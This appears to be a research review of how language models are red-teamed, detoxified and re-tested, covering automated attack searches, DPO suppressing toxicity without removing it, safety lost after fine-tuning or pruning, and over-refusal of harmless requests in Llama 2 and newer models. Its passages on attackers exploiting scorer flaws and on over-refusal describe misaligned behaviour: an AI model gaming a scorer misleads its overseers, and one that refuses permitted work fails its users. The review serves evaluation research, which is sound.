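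Two of the methods imitate known toxic prompts, while four train the attacker with reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to settle on the highest-scoring prompt. Lee and colleagues used a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which aims to produce prompts in proportion to their reward, so that it also produces prompts with somewhat lower rewards. In their full method, they then trained a fresh attacker on all the good prompts the GFlowNet had collected. The copy of Gemma trained on this attacker's prompts was the most robust against the other reinforcement-learning methods. None of the other five copies could reliably resist this attacker's prompts.

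Part of that victory was easy because one of the rival methods, which adds a reward for novelty, had found no prompts that worked even on the original Gemma. Resistance to those prompts is not evidence that retraining helped, so a grid should include the original model as a baseline. The grid also doesn't include a new search for prompts that work on the retrained copies. Its prompts came from attackers trained against the original model, and none of them could adapt to the retrained copies.

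### Training the target during the search

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, found that even GFlowNet attackers kept returning to a few easy kinds of prompt. The formula for the attacker's ideal behaviour helps to explain why. It should produce prompt $x$ with a probability proportional to

$$p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the probability that an ordinary language model would write the prompt, which discourages gibberish, and $r(x)$ is the average score of the target's answers. The constant $\beta$ was 0.1. If two equally natural prompts have average scores of 0.9 and 0.6, the attacker should produce the first $e^3$, or about 20, times as often as the second, so it rarely trains on the second.

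The remedy is to remove the easy successes during the search. Every 1,000 steps, Yun and colleagues trained the target to refuse the prompts the attacker had found so far, then restarted the attacker from scratch. If this lowers the first prompt's score from 0.9 to 0.05, the formula gives the second about 245 times as much weight. The extra training added only 6% to the computing time. At the end, they trained one more attacker on the prompts found in all the rounds and used 1,024 of that attacker's prompts for the final safety training.

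They tested four open models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Llama Guard 2 was the scorer. The defence rate is the share of attack prompts that failed to draw a harmful answer. The published averages cover six methods, and the last column recalculates them without the two that imitate known toxic prompts:

| Prompts used for safety training | Defence rate, all six methods | Defence rate, four trained attackers |
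|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6% | 10.3% |
| GFlowNet | 91.0% | 86.7% |
| GFlowNet with Active Attacks | 99.7% | 99.7% |

The last column is more informative because the two imitation methods hardly ever worked. Even the untrained models resisted about 98% of the prompts from these methods, so including them raises every average without measuring the defences well.

Yun and colleagues also tested each of the two GFlowNet methods against a model trained on the other's prompts. Active Attacks prompts succeeded 31.28% of the time against a model trained on ordinary GFlowNet prompts, while ordinary GFlowNet prompts succeeded 0.07% of the time against a model trained on Active Attacks prompts. The paper's abstract describes this as an improvement from 0.07% to 31.28%, a gain of more than 400 times, but the two figures come from different attackers and different defences. They also cover only the smallest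 of the four models. Averaged over all four, the success rates are 28.14% and 0.24%, a ratio of about 117.

The advantage of Active Attacks is real but hard to express as a single multiple, because even those averages are uncertain. The 31.28% has a standard deviation of 25.5 percentage points over three runs. If each run used 1,024 test prompts, the 0.07% amounts to just two successes in total, and one more would have cut the ratio from over 400 to about 320.

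The new method's prompts were slightly worse at attacking models that had not been safety-trained, succeeding 89% of the time compared with 97% for ordinary GFlowNet prompts. Their advantage appeared only after safety training, as one would expect from attackers trained against partly safety-trained models. A tester who wants prompts that will remain useful therefore shouldn't choose them only by how well they work on the old model.

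The 99.7% still comes from a test more like Samvelyan and colleagues' held-out test, which gave 0.3%, than their new search, which gave 39%, because Yun and colleagues report no new search against the final models. Their attack prompts were at most 20 tokens long and the answers at most 30, so the test excluded long conversations and could cut off an answer before it turned abusive. Llama Guard 2 provided both the attackers' reward and the final scores, and hate is only one of the 11 hazards it covers.

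### Searches that repeat themselves or exploit the scorer

A high success rate can come from a single prompt. Lee and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to train an attacker against Gemma-2b-it, and it succeeded 98% of the time by writing almost the same prompt every time. Those prompts worked on Mistral but never on nine other models. If a developer trained Gemma to refuse that one request, the success rate could drop from 98% to almost zero while nearly all the model's other weaknesses remained.

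Filtering for diversity also changes the success rate. Samvelyan and colleagues normally discard a rewritten prompt if it is too similar to the one it came from. Without this filter, the search succeeded in 99% of cells instead of 92%, but it did so by copying its best prompts from one cell to another. If a tester uses the filter only before training or only afterwards, the two rates are not comparable.

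Researchers usually measure the diversity of prompts by converting each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculating the average distance between them. Yun and colleagues noticed that this average can be high even when all the prompts are about the same thing. In their examples, the ordinary GFlowNet attacker asked in many different ways how to find out where someone lives. They therefore also measure how widely the prompts are spread over the 11 hazards. For toxicity, a tester could instead count distinct combinations of target group and type of abuse.

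An attacker can also succeed by finding mistakes in the scorer. Lee and colleagues trained their attacker with a hate-speech classifier in place of Llama Guard, and it learned to ask for violence against people with made-up names. Llama 2 refused politely, but in the printed examples the classifier gave these exchanges toxicity scores between 0.72 and 0.96, while Llama Guard gave them 0.02 or less. The classifier was apparently reacting to the violent words in the request.

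Samvelyan and colleagues saw a milder version when they used Llama Guard's score to decide which prompts to keep. Success rose according to Llama Guard but fell according to GPT-4. Once prompts reached the maximum score of 1, the search also couldn't identify better ones and almost stopped updating its grid. Asking a judge which of two answers is worse avoids this limit. Sometimes the scorer's definition is at fault. Yun and colleagues' list of successful attacks includes an ordinary question about how doctors treat tetanus, which Llama Guard 2 classified as specialised advice.

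As in a re-test, false alarms can hide an improvement. Missed toxicity is a bigger problem in a search than on a fixed list. If the scorer misses the kind of toxicity that remains in the new model, the attacker gets no reward for finding it and learns to look elsewhere. People should therefore read some of the failed attempts as well as the reported successes.

### What a failed search proves

If a new search finds almost no prompts that still work, a developer may reason that the search was as strong as the first one and covered what users will try, so the improvement will last.

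The search's low success count depends heavily on the scorer. In another experiment, Samvelyan and colleagues wrote 1,000 prompts aimed at 100 specific harmful behaviours from a benchmark. Llama Guard counted 66 successes, while a classifier made for that benchmark counted only 8. Human judgement doesn't fully settle the matter either, since four of the researchers agreed with one another 83% of the time when they labelled 100 answers from other searches. They judged 70% of the answers unsafe, compared with 66% for GPT-4 and 77% for Llama Guard.

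It is harder to establish whether the new search was as strong as the first, because the effort put into a search is a poor guide to its strength. Lee and colleagues ran the method with a novelty reward against Llama-2-7b-chat for more than four days and found no usable prompts. Their GFlowNet collected 9,021 prompts for the same model in under two days. A developer who had used only the novelty-reward method would have reported finding no failures, although the model had thousands. Likewise, PAIR found nothing on Samvelyan and colleagues' retrained Llama 2 model, while their own search still filled 39 cells, although PAIR was looking for more specific behaviours.

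A fair comparison still requires at least an equal budget. If finds come at random at Meta's final rate of 0.45 per hour, a tester who stops after one hour has a 64% chance of finding nothing, and it takes almost seven hours to have a 95% chance of at least one find. Publishing the number of finds after one, five and twenty hours, or after 100, 500 and 2,000 iterations, is more useful than publishing a single total because it shows whether the search was still making progress when it ended.

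The best way to check a search's strength is to rerun it on the old model. If it misses the known weaknesses there, finding none in the new model is very little evidence that the new model has none. A tester can also train a copy of the new model to have a particular weakness, such as insulting people whenever a certain topic comes up, and see whether the search finds it.

Such trials make it possible to estimate what a failed search is worth. Suppose $\pi$ is the probability, before the search, that the model has a certain kind of weakness, and $d$ is the probability that the search would find it if it exists. After a search that finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the weakness exists anyway:

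$$\frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d)+(1-\pi)}$$

If the probability of such a weakness is 50% before a search, it falls to 9% when a search that catches 90% of them finds nothing. It falls only to 41% if the search catches 30%. A search that could never find the weakness leaves the probability at 50%, however long it runs. The estimate depends on trials with planted weaknesses, which may be easier to find than natural ones.

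Few searches cover what users will try. Samvelyan and colleagues' grid has fixed categories, so nothing steers the search toward a style of attack that isn't on the list. Ganguli and colleagues asked their workers to avoid obvious profanity, which encouraged creativity but left out many crude messages that real users send. English-speaking testers will mostly miss insults in other languages. Most ordinary users never try to provoke the model, so a search can find many failures in a model that rarely abuses anyone in normal use. To estimate how often abuse occurs in normal use, testers need a sample of ordinary prompts.

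Two independent searches can give a rough idea of how much both have missed. Suppose one team finds 40 different kinds of failure, another finds 30, and 20 kinds appear on both lists. The second team found half of the kinds on the first team's list. If its 30 kinds are also half of all the kinds that exist, the total is 60, and the teams together have found 50. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The true total is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy failures, and the method can't count kinds that neither team could have discovered.

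Even if all three premises are true, the improvement may not last. The premises describe one version of the model, with one system message, tested against the attack methods that existed at the time. Attackers can develop better methods, and the developer can change the model.

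## Why toxicity can return after it seemed to be gone

Developers can accidentally make a detoxified model toxic again when they change it. For example, two detoxified models might pass every prompt in a re-test, even though model A can no longer produce toxic text and model B still can but has been trained not to start. If a shop then trained both on its customer-service emails, which contain no abuse, model B could begin to insult people while model A stayed polite. The re-test would not have revealed this risk, because both models' answers were equally harmless.

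Other observations could have told them apart:

| Observation | A: ability removed | B: ability suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs on the old prompts | Not toxic | Not toxic |
| Probability of a toxic next word | About as low as in a model that never learned abuse | Lower than before, but perhaps still substantial |
| Internal parts that promoted abuse | Gone or without effect | Still in place |
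| Small change to the weights | Output stays clean | Abuse may return |
| Further training on harmless text | Output stays clean | Abuse may return |

If a small change or some harmless training brings the abuse back, the model had almost certainly kept the ability. If the abuse stays away, the tester may just have tried the wrong change. A third model that never learned much abuse, such as one trained from scratch on filtered text, is useful for comparison. Any language model can learn insults from enough examples, so the tester can compare how many each model needs. If the detoxified model turns abusive after 100 examples and the filtered one needs 10,000, the detoxified model still had most of the ability.

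The probability of a toxic word can reveal suppression before any toxic output appears. Suppose the next word is either an insult or something harmless, and let $g$ be the natural logarithm of the harmless word's probability divided by the insult's. The insult then has a probability of $1/(1+e^{g})$. *MetaSteer* (2026), a paper on steering language models, approximates DPO as adding a fixed direction to the model's internal state. For a given pair of words, that raises $g$ by a fixed amount. With invented numbers:

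| Stage | $g$ | Chance of the insult at temperature 1 | Word at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −2 | 88% | Insult |
| DPO adds 5 | 3 | 5% | Harmless |
| Later training takes back 2 | 1 | 27% | Harmless |
| Later training takes back 4 | −1 | 73% | Insult |

A re-test at temperature 0 would show no change until later training had undone more than 3 of the 5 units. Recording $g$ for a fixed set of prompts would show the change much earlier, but it requires access to the model's probabilities.

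In three examples from Lee and colleagues, the original GPT-2's most likely next word is the same swear word. After preference tuning, a harmless word is most likely in each example, but the swear word is still among the top five.

### What preference tuning left in place

To find out why, Lee and colleagues compared the inside of GPT-2 Medium before and after DPO. Each of the model's 24 layers contains a feed-forward block of 4,096 neurons, which reads the current internal state $x$ and adds something to it:

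$$\text{output}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

The key vector $k_i$ determines which states activate neuron $i$, and the value vector $v_i$ is what the neuron adds when it is active. The function $\sigma$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into values near zero.

The researchers' classifier, which sorted 94% of unseen comments correctly, had found a toxic direction. They picked the 128 value vectors that pointed closest to this direction. The words that the top vectors make more likely were mostly swear words, sexual terms and insults such as "idiots" and "losers". Subtracting one of these vectors from the last layer's state lowered the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, so the vectors influence what the model writes.

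DPO lowered the score further, to 0.208, but barely changed these vectors. Their cosine similarity before and after training was above 0.99, where 1 means the same direction, and the same was true of every other parameter. The toxic neurons responded less strongly because many tiny weight changes in earlier layers together shifted the model's internal state away from the states that activate those neurons. Lee and colleagues describe this as bypassing the toxic regions instead of removing them.

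To test this explanation, researchers enlarged the key vectors of a handful of toxic neurons, out of 98,304 in total. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before detoxification. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, hardly moved (23.34 before the change and 23.30 after), so a routine quality check would have missed the reversal.

This is strong evidence that the detoxified GPT-2 resembles model B, but weaker evidence that the old route to toxic text had reopened. The change made those neurons more sensitive than they had ever been, and might have made the original GPT-2 more toxic too. Making the same change to the original model would help show whether it does.

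Lee and colleagues suspect that DPO's penalty for drifting far from the original model keeps the changes small and spreads them across the layers. Once the model is reliably more likely to write harmless continuations than toxic ones, removing its ability to write toxic ones does little to reduce the training loss.

### How much the toxic neurons explain

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, agree that a model can still produce toxic text after DPO, but dispute how DPO suppresses this ability. They repeated the DPO training on GPT-2 Medium and three larger models. In each original model, they then fixed the 256 most toxic neurons at their average activation after DPO and changed nothing else. If DPO worked mainly by lowering the activation of those neurons, this should have reproduced most of the fall in toxicity.

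| Model | Original | After DPO | Only toxic neurons changed | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16% |

(These scores come from Detoxify and Lee and colleagues' from Perspective, which is probably why GPT-2 Medium starts higher here on the same 1,199 prompts.)

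The neurons that Lee and colleagues singled out therefore account for at most a quarter of the effect. According to Yang and colleagues, the rest comes from small shifts in neurons throughout the model. Between 52% and 58% of neurons moved the internal state away from the toxic direction and the others moved it towards that direction, but the first group had the larger combined effect. When the researchers copied only the helpful shifts into the original models, toxicity fell below the DPO level in GPT-2 Medium and Mistral and came close to it in the other two. Some of this reduction is to be expected, because they had selected the neurons for having shifted in the helpful direction.

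*Projecting Out the Malice* supports the view that toxicity is spread across many neurons. Switching off the 500 most toxic neurons lowered the toxicity score by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in a small Qwen3 model. But Li and colleagues greatly reduced mGPT's toxicity by turning down just 36 neurons. Both results may be right, since the two studies used different models and chose neurons in different ways.

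Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO leaves harmful abilities "thinly masked" and that small disruptions anywhere in the model could bring them back. They base this on how the shifts are distributed and did not test it by disrupting a detoxified model. Their editing method does show that small changes can reduce toxicity without any training. Changing the activations of 55% of neurons by 1% each lowered toxicity at least as much as DPO did in all four models.

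However, those 1% changes all pushed in the same direction, which accidental changes usually don't. If 100,000 neurons each shift the state by one unit, the total is 100,000 units when all the shifts are in the same direction, but typically about 316, the square root of 100,000, when each shift is equally likely to go either way. Further training changes many weights toward the same objective, so it should be more likely to undo detoxification than random errors of the same size.

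### Trying to remove toxic directions

If the ability is spread over many neurons, switching off a few of them will not remove it. Several research groups have instead looked for directions in the internal state that toxic text has in common. *Projecting Out the Malice* introduces one such method, called GLOSS:

1. Run 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences through the model and find the main directions in which their internal states differ at each layer.
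2. Translate each direction into words, and keep the directions that produce the most entries from a list of offensive words.
3. Combine these into one small set of directions that applies to all layers.
4. Edit the output weights $W$ of the feed-forward blocks so that they can no longer add anything along those directions.

The edit is a projection, where $P$ picks out the part of a vector that lies along the toxic directions and $I$ leaves a vector unchanged:

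$$W_{\text{new}} = (I - P)\,W$$

Unlike DPO, this does delete something from the weights. A control experiment suggests that it deletes the right thing, since removing an equal number of unrelated directions left the toxicity of Qwen3-8B almost unchanged (0.462 compared with 0.452). But the toxicity scores cannot show that the ability has gone. One of the rival methods, Self-Examination, has the model check its own answer, try again up to three times if the answer looks harmful, and then decline. It leaves the weights alone, so it removes nothing. On the challenging subset of RealToxicityPrompts the two methods scored as follows:

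| Model | Unchanged | Self-Examination | GLOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.452 | 0.243 | 0.253 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.427 | 0.248 | 0.245 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.469 | 0.242 | 0.214 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.424 | 0.276 | 0.228 |

The two Qwen3-8B versions are a real example of the problem with models A and B. Someone who saw only their scores could not tell which had edited weights.

Toxicity can also return after GLOSS. The method edits the feed-forward blocks but not the attention blocks, which carry information between tokens and can still write along the toxic directions. It edits only from the sixth layer onward in Qwen3-8B and from the twentieth in Gemma2-9B, so earlier layers keep their original weights. It picks directions using a list of offensive words, so it may miss politely worded prejudice. Its tests score only the first ten tokens of each output.

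A better test of removal would start with a GLOSS model and a DPO model that have the same toxicity score, train both on the same harmless text, and measure toxicity at regular intervals. If the GLOSS model needed far more training before toxicity returned, the edit would have removed something that DPO leaves in place. In its main experiments, *Projecting Out the Malice* scores the edited models without training them further.

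Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, make a similar projection while the model is running. They find the toxic directions by calculating which changes in the last layer's state would most affect the probability of toxic words. For each token, they then replace the state $h$ with

$$h' = h - \beta P h$$

where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. This lowered the toxicity score of Mistral-7B by 38%. With $\beta = 0.8$, a fifth of the toxic part would remain. With $\beta = 1$, none of it would reach the output, but all the earlier layers would still compute it. The weights don't change, so the method suppresses toxicity by design, which may be good enough if the developer controls the servers.

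Beniwal and Singh (2026), in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, tried temporary scaling and permanent edits on five models with roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters. Their permanent edit subtracts a correction that grows as the input looks more like an average toxic prompt. Although this changes the weights, it works more by detecting toxic prompts than by removing toxicity from the model, so an innocent-looking prompt that leads to abuse would receive little correction.

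In the paper's experiments, the layers most associated with toxicity also differed between models. They were among the first seven layers in TinyLlama but around layers 19 to 23 in Llama-3.2-3B, even though the paper's abstract locates toxicity mainly in early layers. Editing the feed-forward blocks reduced unsafe outputs by 6.4 percentage points in TinyLlama and 5.6 in Llama, while editing only the attention blocks increased them by 4.6 and 3.6 points. A developer who moves an edit from one model to another therefore can't assume it will still work.

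Researchers who try to make models unlearn dangerous facts have run into a similar difficulty. One common method trains the model to produce a fixed, meaningless internal state in response to unwanted text. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports that a version of this method worked poorly on toxicity. The paper attributes this to the way toxicity is distributed across layers, and it introduces a method that acts on several layers at once.

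### Further training on harmless data

Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, provide direct evidence that ordinary training can bring toxicity back. They studied six small open models from Google, Meta and Microsoft. They gave each developer's chat version one round of further training on Dolly, a set of 15,000 instructions and answers on topics such as summarising and answering questions. No toxic text was deliberately included in Dolly. They trained on a single, fairly modest graphics processor using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones.

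They tested every version on 2,400 prompts. Of these, 1,000 were a random sample from RealToxicityPrompts, 1,000 were prompts from the same collection with high scores for severe toxicity, and 400 concerned race, gender, age or religion. The models wrote up to 50 tokens at temperature 0. The scorer was a classifier for hate speech against groups, so it may have missed ordinary personal insults. The share of toxic outputs was:

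| Model | Base model | Developer's chat version | After training on Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | not released | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | not released | 3.9% | 6.4% |

The developers' own tuning lowered toxicity in all four models with an available base version. But one category may have become worse in Llama-2, which produced toxic text for 7 of the 100 gender prompts before tuning and 15 afterwards. A difference that size could be due to chance.

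Training on Dolly then raised toxicity in five of the six models. Gemma-2-2B went from about 14 toxic outputs to 144, which wiped out nearly all of Google's improvement. The exception was Llama-2, whose small fall could be noise. (The paper's text gives the fall as 0.1 points, while its table gives 0.5.)

Hawkins and colleagues suggest two explanations and leave choosing between them to future work. The new training may make a model forget its safety training, in which case its toxicity should return to the base model's rate. Alternatively, the model may pick up patterns from the new data, in which case different models trained on the same data should end up with similar toxicity rates.

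Their figures fit the second explanation somewhat better. Gemma-2B went well past its base rate, and Llama-2 moved slightly further from its base rate. The chat versions ranged from 0.6% to 6.3%, but after training on Dolly all six models were between 5.8% and 8.8%. This is only a hint, since it comes from six models and one dataset, and both processes could contribute.

Compression, as well as training on Dolly, may have raised the toxicity scores. The names of five of the six retrained models suggest that the researchers trained compressed versions, which store each weight in 4 bits. The sixth, Phi-3.5-mini, has no such label and its score still rose by 2.5 points, so compression probably isn't the only cause. Training on Dolly may also have made the models more willing to continue an unfinished sentence instead of commenting on it, which would raise the toxicity score without making them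 more abusive in conversation.

Hawkins and colleagues then tested 12 popular versions that other people had made and uploaded to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The stated purpose of the training did not reliably predict how toxicity would change. A Llama-2 version tuned to stop refusing requests produced toxic text 10.0% of the time, compared with 6.3% for Meta's chat version. A Gemma-2-2B version with the same aim barely changed, from 0.6% to 0.8%. On the severe prompts, Llama-3.1's rate rose from 7.2% to 10.2% in a version tuned for Chinese and fell to 5.7% in one tuned for German. None of the 12 versions came with published safety results.

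### Which changes call for another test

The best-supported reason to test again is further training of any kind, including training or editing meant to make the model safer. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers corrected ten unsafe behaviours one at a time and tested all ten after every edit. Each edit should have reduced the number of failures, but even in Qwen2-7B, the most robust of their models in an earlier analysis, the results got worse once they had targeted more than eight behaviours. A developer who fixes one kind of abuse should therefore re-test the kinds fixed earlier.

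Merging combines the weights of two models, often by averaging them, to get the strengths of both. The approximation in *MetaSteer* suggests how this could weaken detoxification. Suppose DPO raised $g$ by 5 units, from −2 to 3, and someone averages the resulting model with a version of the same model that never had DPO. If the effects add up, half the shift remains and $g$ falls to 0.5, which raises the chance of the insult from 5% to 38%. This is only a prediction, and the second model may have had other safety training. Still, Lee and colleagues found that DPO's weight changes were tiny, so it is plausible that averaging would dilute them.

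Compression saves memory by storing weights less precisely or by pruning, which deletes some of them. Kübler and colleagues found that the damage to accuracy varied between compressed Llama models. Yang and colleagues cite a study in which pruning 3% of a model's parameters was enough to undo its safety training. The researchers in that study chose the parameters for this purpose, so ordinary compression should usually do less damage. But the people who compress a model often aren't the ones who detoxified it, and they may check only its accuracy.

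Changing the system message can change a model's toxicity even if its weights stay the same. In *Projecting Out the Malice*, adding an instruction to behave responsibly lowered the toxicity score from 0.452 to 0.343 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.424 to 0.395 for Gemma2-9B. Removing the instruction would presumably raise the score again. Samvelyan and colleagues also found Llama 2 harder to attack with their search when it had an older, more cautious system message.

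The evidence on chat templates is less direct. Yang and colleagues cite research that found safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. The template comes just before those tokens, so even a small formatting change could affect whether an answer opens with a refusal or an insult.

A model also needs retesting after a change of server software if part of its detoxification runs outside the weights, as it does in Self-Examination and in Singh and colleagues' method. If an engineer moves the model to a new server and leaves that step out, users get the original model.

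After any of these changes, it is best to run the base model, the detoxified model and the changed model on the same prompts. Including the base model shows how much of the original improvement has been lost. Testers can then run a new search for failures that the fixed prompts miss.

The number of prompts needed depends on the smallest increase the tester wants to detect. About 200 would usually be enough to detect a jump as large as Gemma-2-2B's, from 0.6% to 6.0%. An 80% chance of detecting a smaller rise like Phi-3.5-mini's, from 3.9% to 6.4%, would require about 1,200 prompts if the tester compared only the two overall rates.

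## When a lower toxicity score comes from a worse model

A change to a model can also lower its toxicity score by damaging the model. A model that answers every prompt with the same word, a blank response or a refusal would pass a re-test, a held-out test and a new search, because those tests count only abusive outputs.

Shorter answers also lower the score, since they contain fewer words that could be abusive. If each word had an independent 0.1% chance of being abusive, a model that cut its answers from 100 words to 10 would look almost ten times safer, even though its word choice hadn't improved.

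### Repetition that counts as safe

The "Car" answer comes from *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, which calls such results pseudo-detoxification. Knowledge editing makes small, targeted changes to a model's weights, usually to correct a single fact. The paper's main method, DINM, finds where to edit by comparing the model's internal states for safe and unsafe text.

The researchers edited six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on 50 attacks, each combining a harmful question with wording meant to get past the model's safeguards. One of Google's Gemini models judged whether the answers were safe. A separate program flagged severe repetition, such as one token filling most of the output or a loop at the end. Strong edits with DINM removed nearly all the unsafe answers, but Llama3-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-7B then produced almost nothing except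 repetition. Only Qwen2-7B showed no noticeable repetition.

The researchers then counted both repetitive and unsafe outputs as failures, and chose the settings with the fewest. For Mistral-7B, they cut the learning rate (the size of each weight change) to a tenth of its earlier value and the number of editing steps from 10 to 2. But gentler edits left more unsafe answers, and extra steps at a low learning rate soon stopped helping. In their experiment with ten successive edits, failures fell steadily only in Llama2-7B.

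DINM did work well on Qwen2-7B, cutting its unsafe answers from 84 to 7 on another set of 100 English attacks. People agreed with the safety classifier on at least 95% of Qwen2-7B's outputs, but the researchers chose this model for the check because it repeated itself least, so the check is weak evidence of how the classifier handles nonsense. The repetition detector also catches only extreme cases, and a fluent answer to some other question would still count as safe. The paper's own example of a safe answer is a refusal, so a model that declined every request would have no failures.

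### Worse predictions of harmless text

Testers can look for broader damage by checking how well the model predicts text that people wrote. The usual measure is the loss per token, which for a text of $n$ tokens is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln P(x_t \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})$$

A lower loss $L$ means better predictions, and perplexity is $e^L$. Welbl and colleagues found that their strictest filtering of the training data raised the loss from 2.62 to 3.52 on web documents that Perspective rated as toxic. Much of that rise is intended, since a detoxified model should assign abuse a low probability. But the loss also rose from 2.30 to 2.47 on the least toxic documents, a 19% increase in perplexity.

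Overall, the filtered model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered one a third of its size. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, its accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Some of this drop may come from training on only 22% of the documents, regardless of which ones were kept. Training another model on a random 22% would have shown how much. The damage was hard to spot by reading the outputs, because human ratings of grammar, comprehensibility and consistency changed by at most 4%.

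### Whose language the model loses

Detoxifying a model can reduce its quality mainly for certain groups. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, detoxified a mid-sized GPT-2 in four ways and tested it on tweets. One of these methods, PPLM, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in what they call White-aligned English, and by 4.3 on non-toxic tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

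They also compared tweets in African-American English with equivalents in White-aligned English. The original GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the African-American English versions. With GeDi, a decoding method that uses a second, smaller model to steer token choices, the ratio rose as they increased the steering strength, reaching almost 400 at the strongest setting. That figure is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its usual size.

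Crowdworkers saw the same pattern in generated text. All the detoxified models tended to change the subject when given the first half of a tweet in African-American English. When workers chose which continuation stayed on topic better, they picked GeDi's only half as often for these prompts as for prompts in White-aligned English.

Xu and colleagues blame the labelled comments used for detoxification. Labellers who don't know the dialect often mistake it for abuse. Many abusive comments also target minorities, so the names of these groups appear unusually often in the toxic examples. A method that learns from these comments steers the model away from the dialect and the group names as well as from the abuse.

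Welbl and colleagues found similar effects from filtering training data. Their original model predicted text about actresses and actors almost equally well (losses of 3.414 and 3.412), but the filtered models did worse on actresses. Before filtering, text about Hispanic Americans was easier to predict than text about any other ethnic group they tested, but its loss rose the most. Someone who compared groups only after filtering could have missed this. The loss on African-American English was already higher than on White-aligned English before filtering, and it also rose more.

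A system's loss can rise only slightly even when it has nearly stopped producing text about a group. Suppose a filter on the finished outputs discards 99% of passages about actresses. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter keeps every text with a probability of at least $\epsilon$, the loss per token rises by at most $-\ln(\epsilon)/n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens in the text. For $\epsilon = 0.01$ and passages of 100 tokens, that limit is 0.046, far less than the 0.17 rise that their data filtering caused on harmless documents. To find this kind of damage, a tester has to ask for text about each group and count how often the system provides it.

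### Refusing harmless requests

In a chat model, the damage often takes the form of over-refusal. Suppose a developer tests an old model and two candidate replacements on 200 elicitation prompts and 800 harmless requests, with these invented results:

| | Old model | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic outputs (200 elicitation prompts) | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| Harmless requests refused (of 800) | 8 | 16 | 200 |
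| Harmless requests answered with nonsense (of 800) | 8 | 8 | 40 |
| All failures | 56 | 34 | 244 |

Candidate B has the lower toxicity score, but it fails 30% of the harmless requests, compared with 3% for candidate A. B produces 6 fewer toxic outputs than A and fails 216 more harmless requests. Adding these failures together would treat an insult and a refusal as equally bad, which they usually aren't, but a developer would have to consider one toxic output worse than 36 failed answers to prefer B.

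The case for B is even weaker in ordinary use, where hostile prompts are rarer than in the test. If 100 out of 10,000 messages resemble the elicitation prompts, B produces 3 fewer toxic outputs than A but fails 2,673 more harmless requests, which is 891 additional failures for each toxic output it avoids.

Meta's Llama 2 chat models show a real version of this trade-off. Meta had reported no toxic outputs from them on ToxiGen. Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues (2024), in *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*, took stereotypes from ToxiGen's hateful examples and turned them into harmless unfinished sentences, with a name in place of the group. Their 1,792 prompts, run three times on each of four models, produced 21,504 outputs, which people labelled by hand:

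| | Llama 1 7B | Llama 2 chat 7B | Llama 2 chat 13B | Llama 2 chat 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless answer | 91% | 74% | 75% | 55% |
| Partial or failed answer | 3% | 4% | 5% | 1% |
| Refusal | 0% | 19% | 17% | 35% |
| Refusal with a harmful explanation | 0% | 3% | 3% | 9% |
| Harmful answer | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Harmful answers almost disappeared, but the largest model refused 44% of the harmless prompts. A chat model completed "John got into the plane to" by writing that he flew to Hawaii, but when the name was changed to "Mohammed", it declined to refer to "harmful or violent acts". A toxicity classifier did not flag such refusals because their tone is polite.

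The 13-billion-parameter model gave ordinary refusals to 27% of prompts with Muslim names and 4% of those with White American names. For the largest model, the figures were 40% and 26%. Part of the difference between Llama 1 and Llama 2 may arise because only the chat models received an instruction to fill in a blank, but that can't explain the differences between names within one model.

### Newer chat models

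Later studies still find uneven refusals. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hateful messages without the abuse, which is a harmless request about harmful text. They counted answers with unnecessary moral advice as refusals, and refusal rates ranged from about 3% to 32%, depending on the model and the collection of messages. The share of messages about nationality was 1.63 times as high among the refusals as among all messages. The refused messages also tended to be more toxic, and this ratio does not adjust for that, so the target group may not fully explain the difference.

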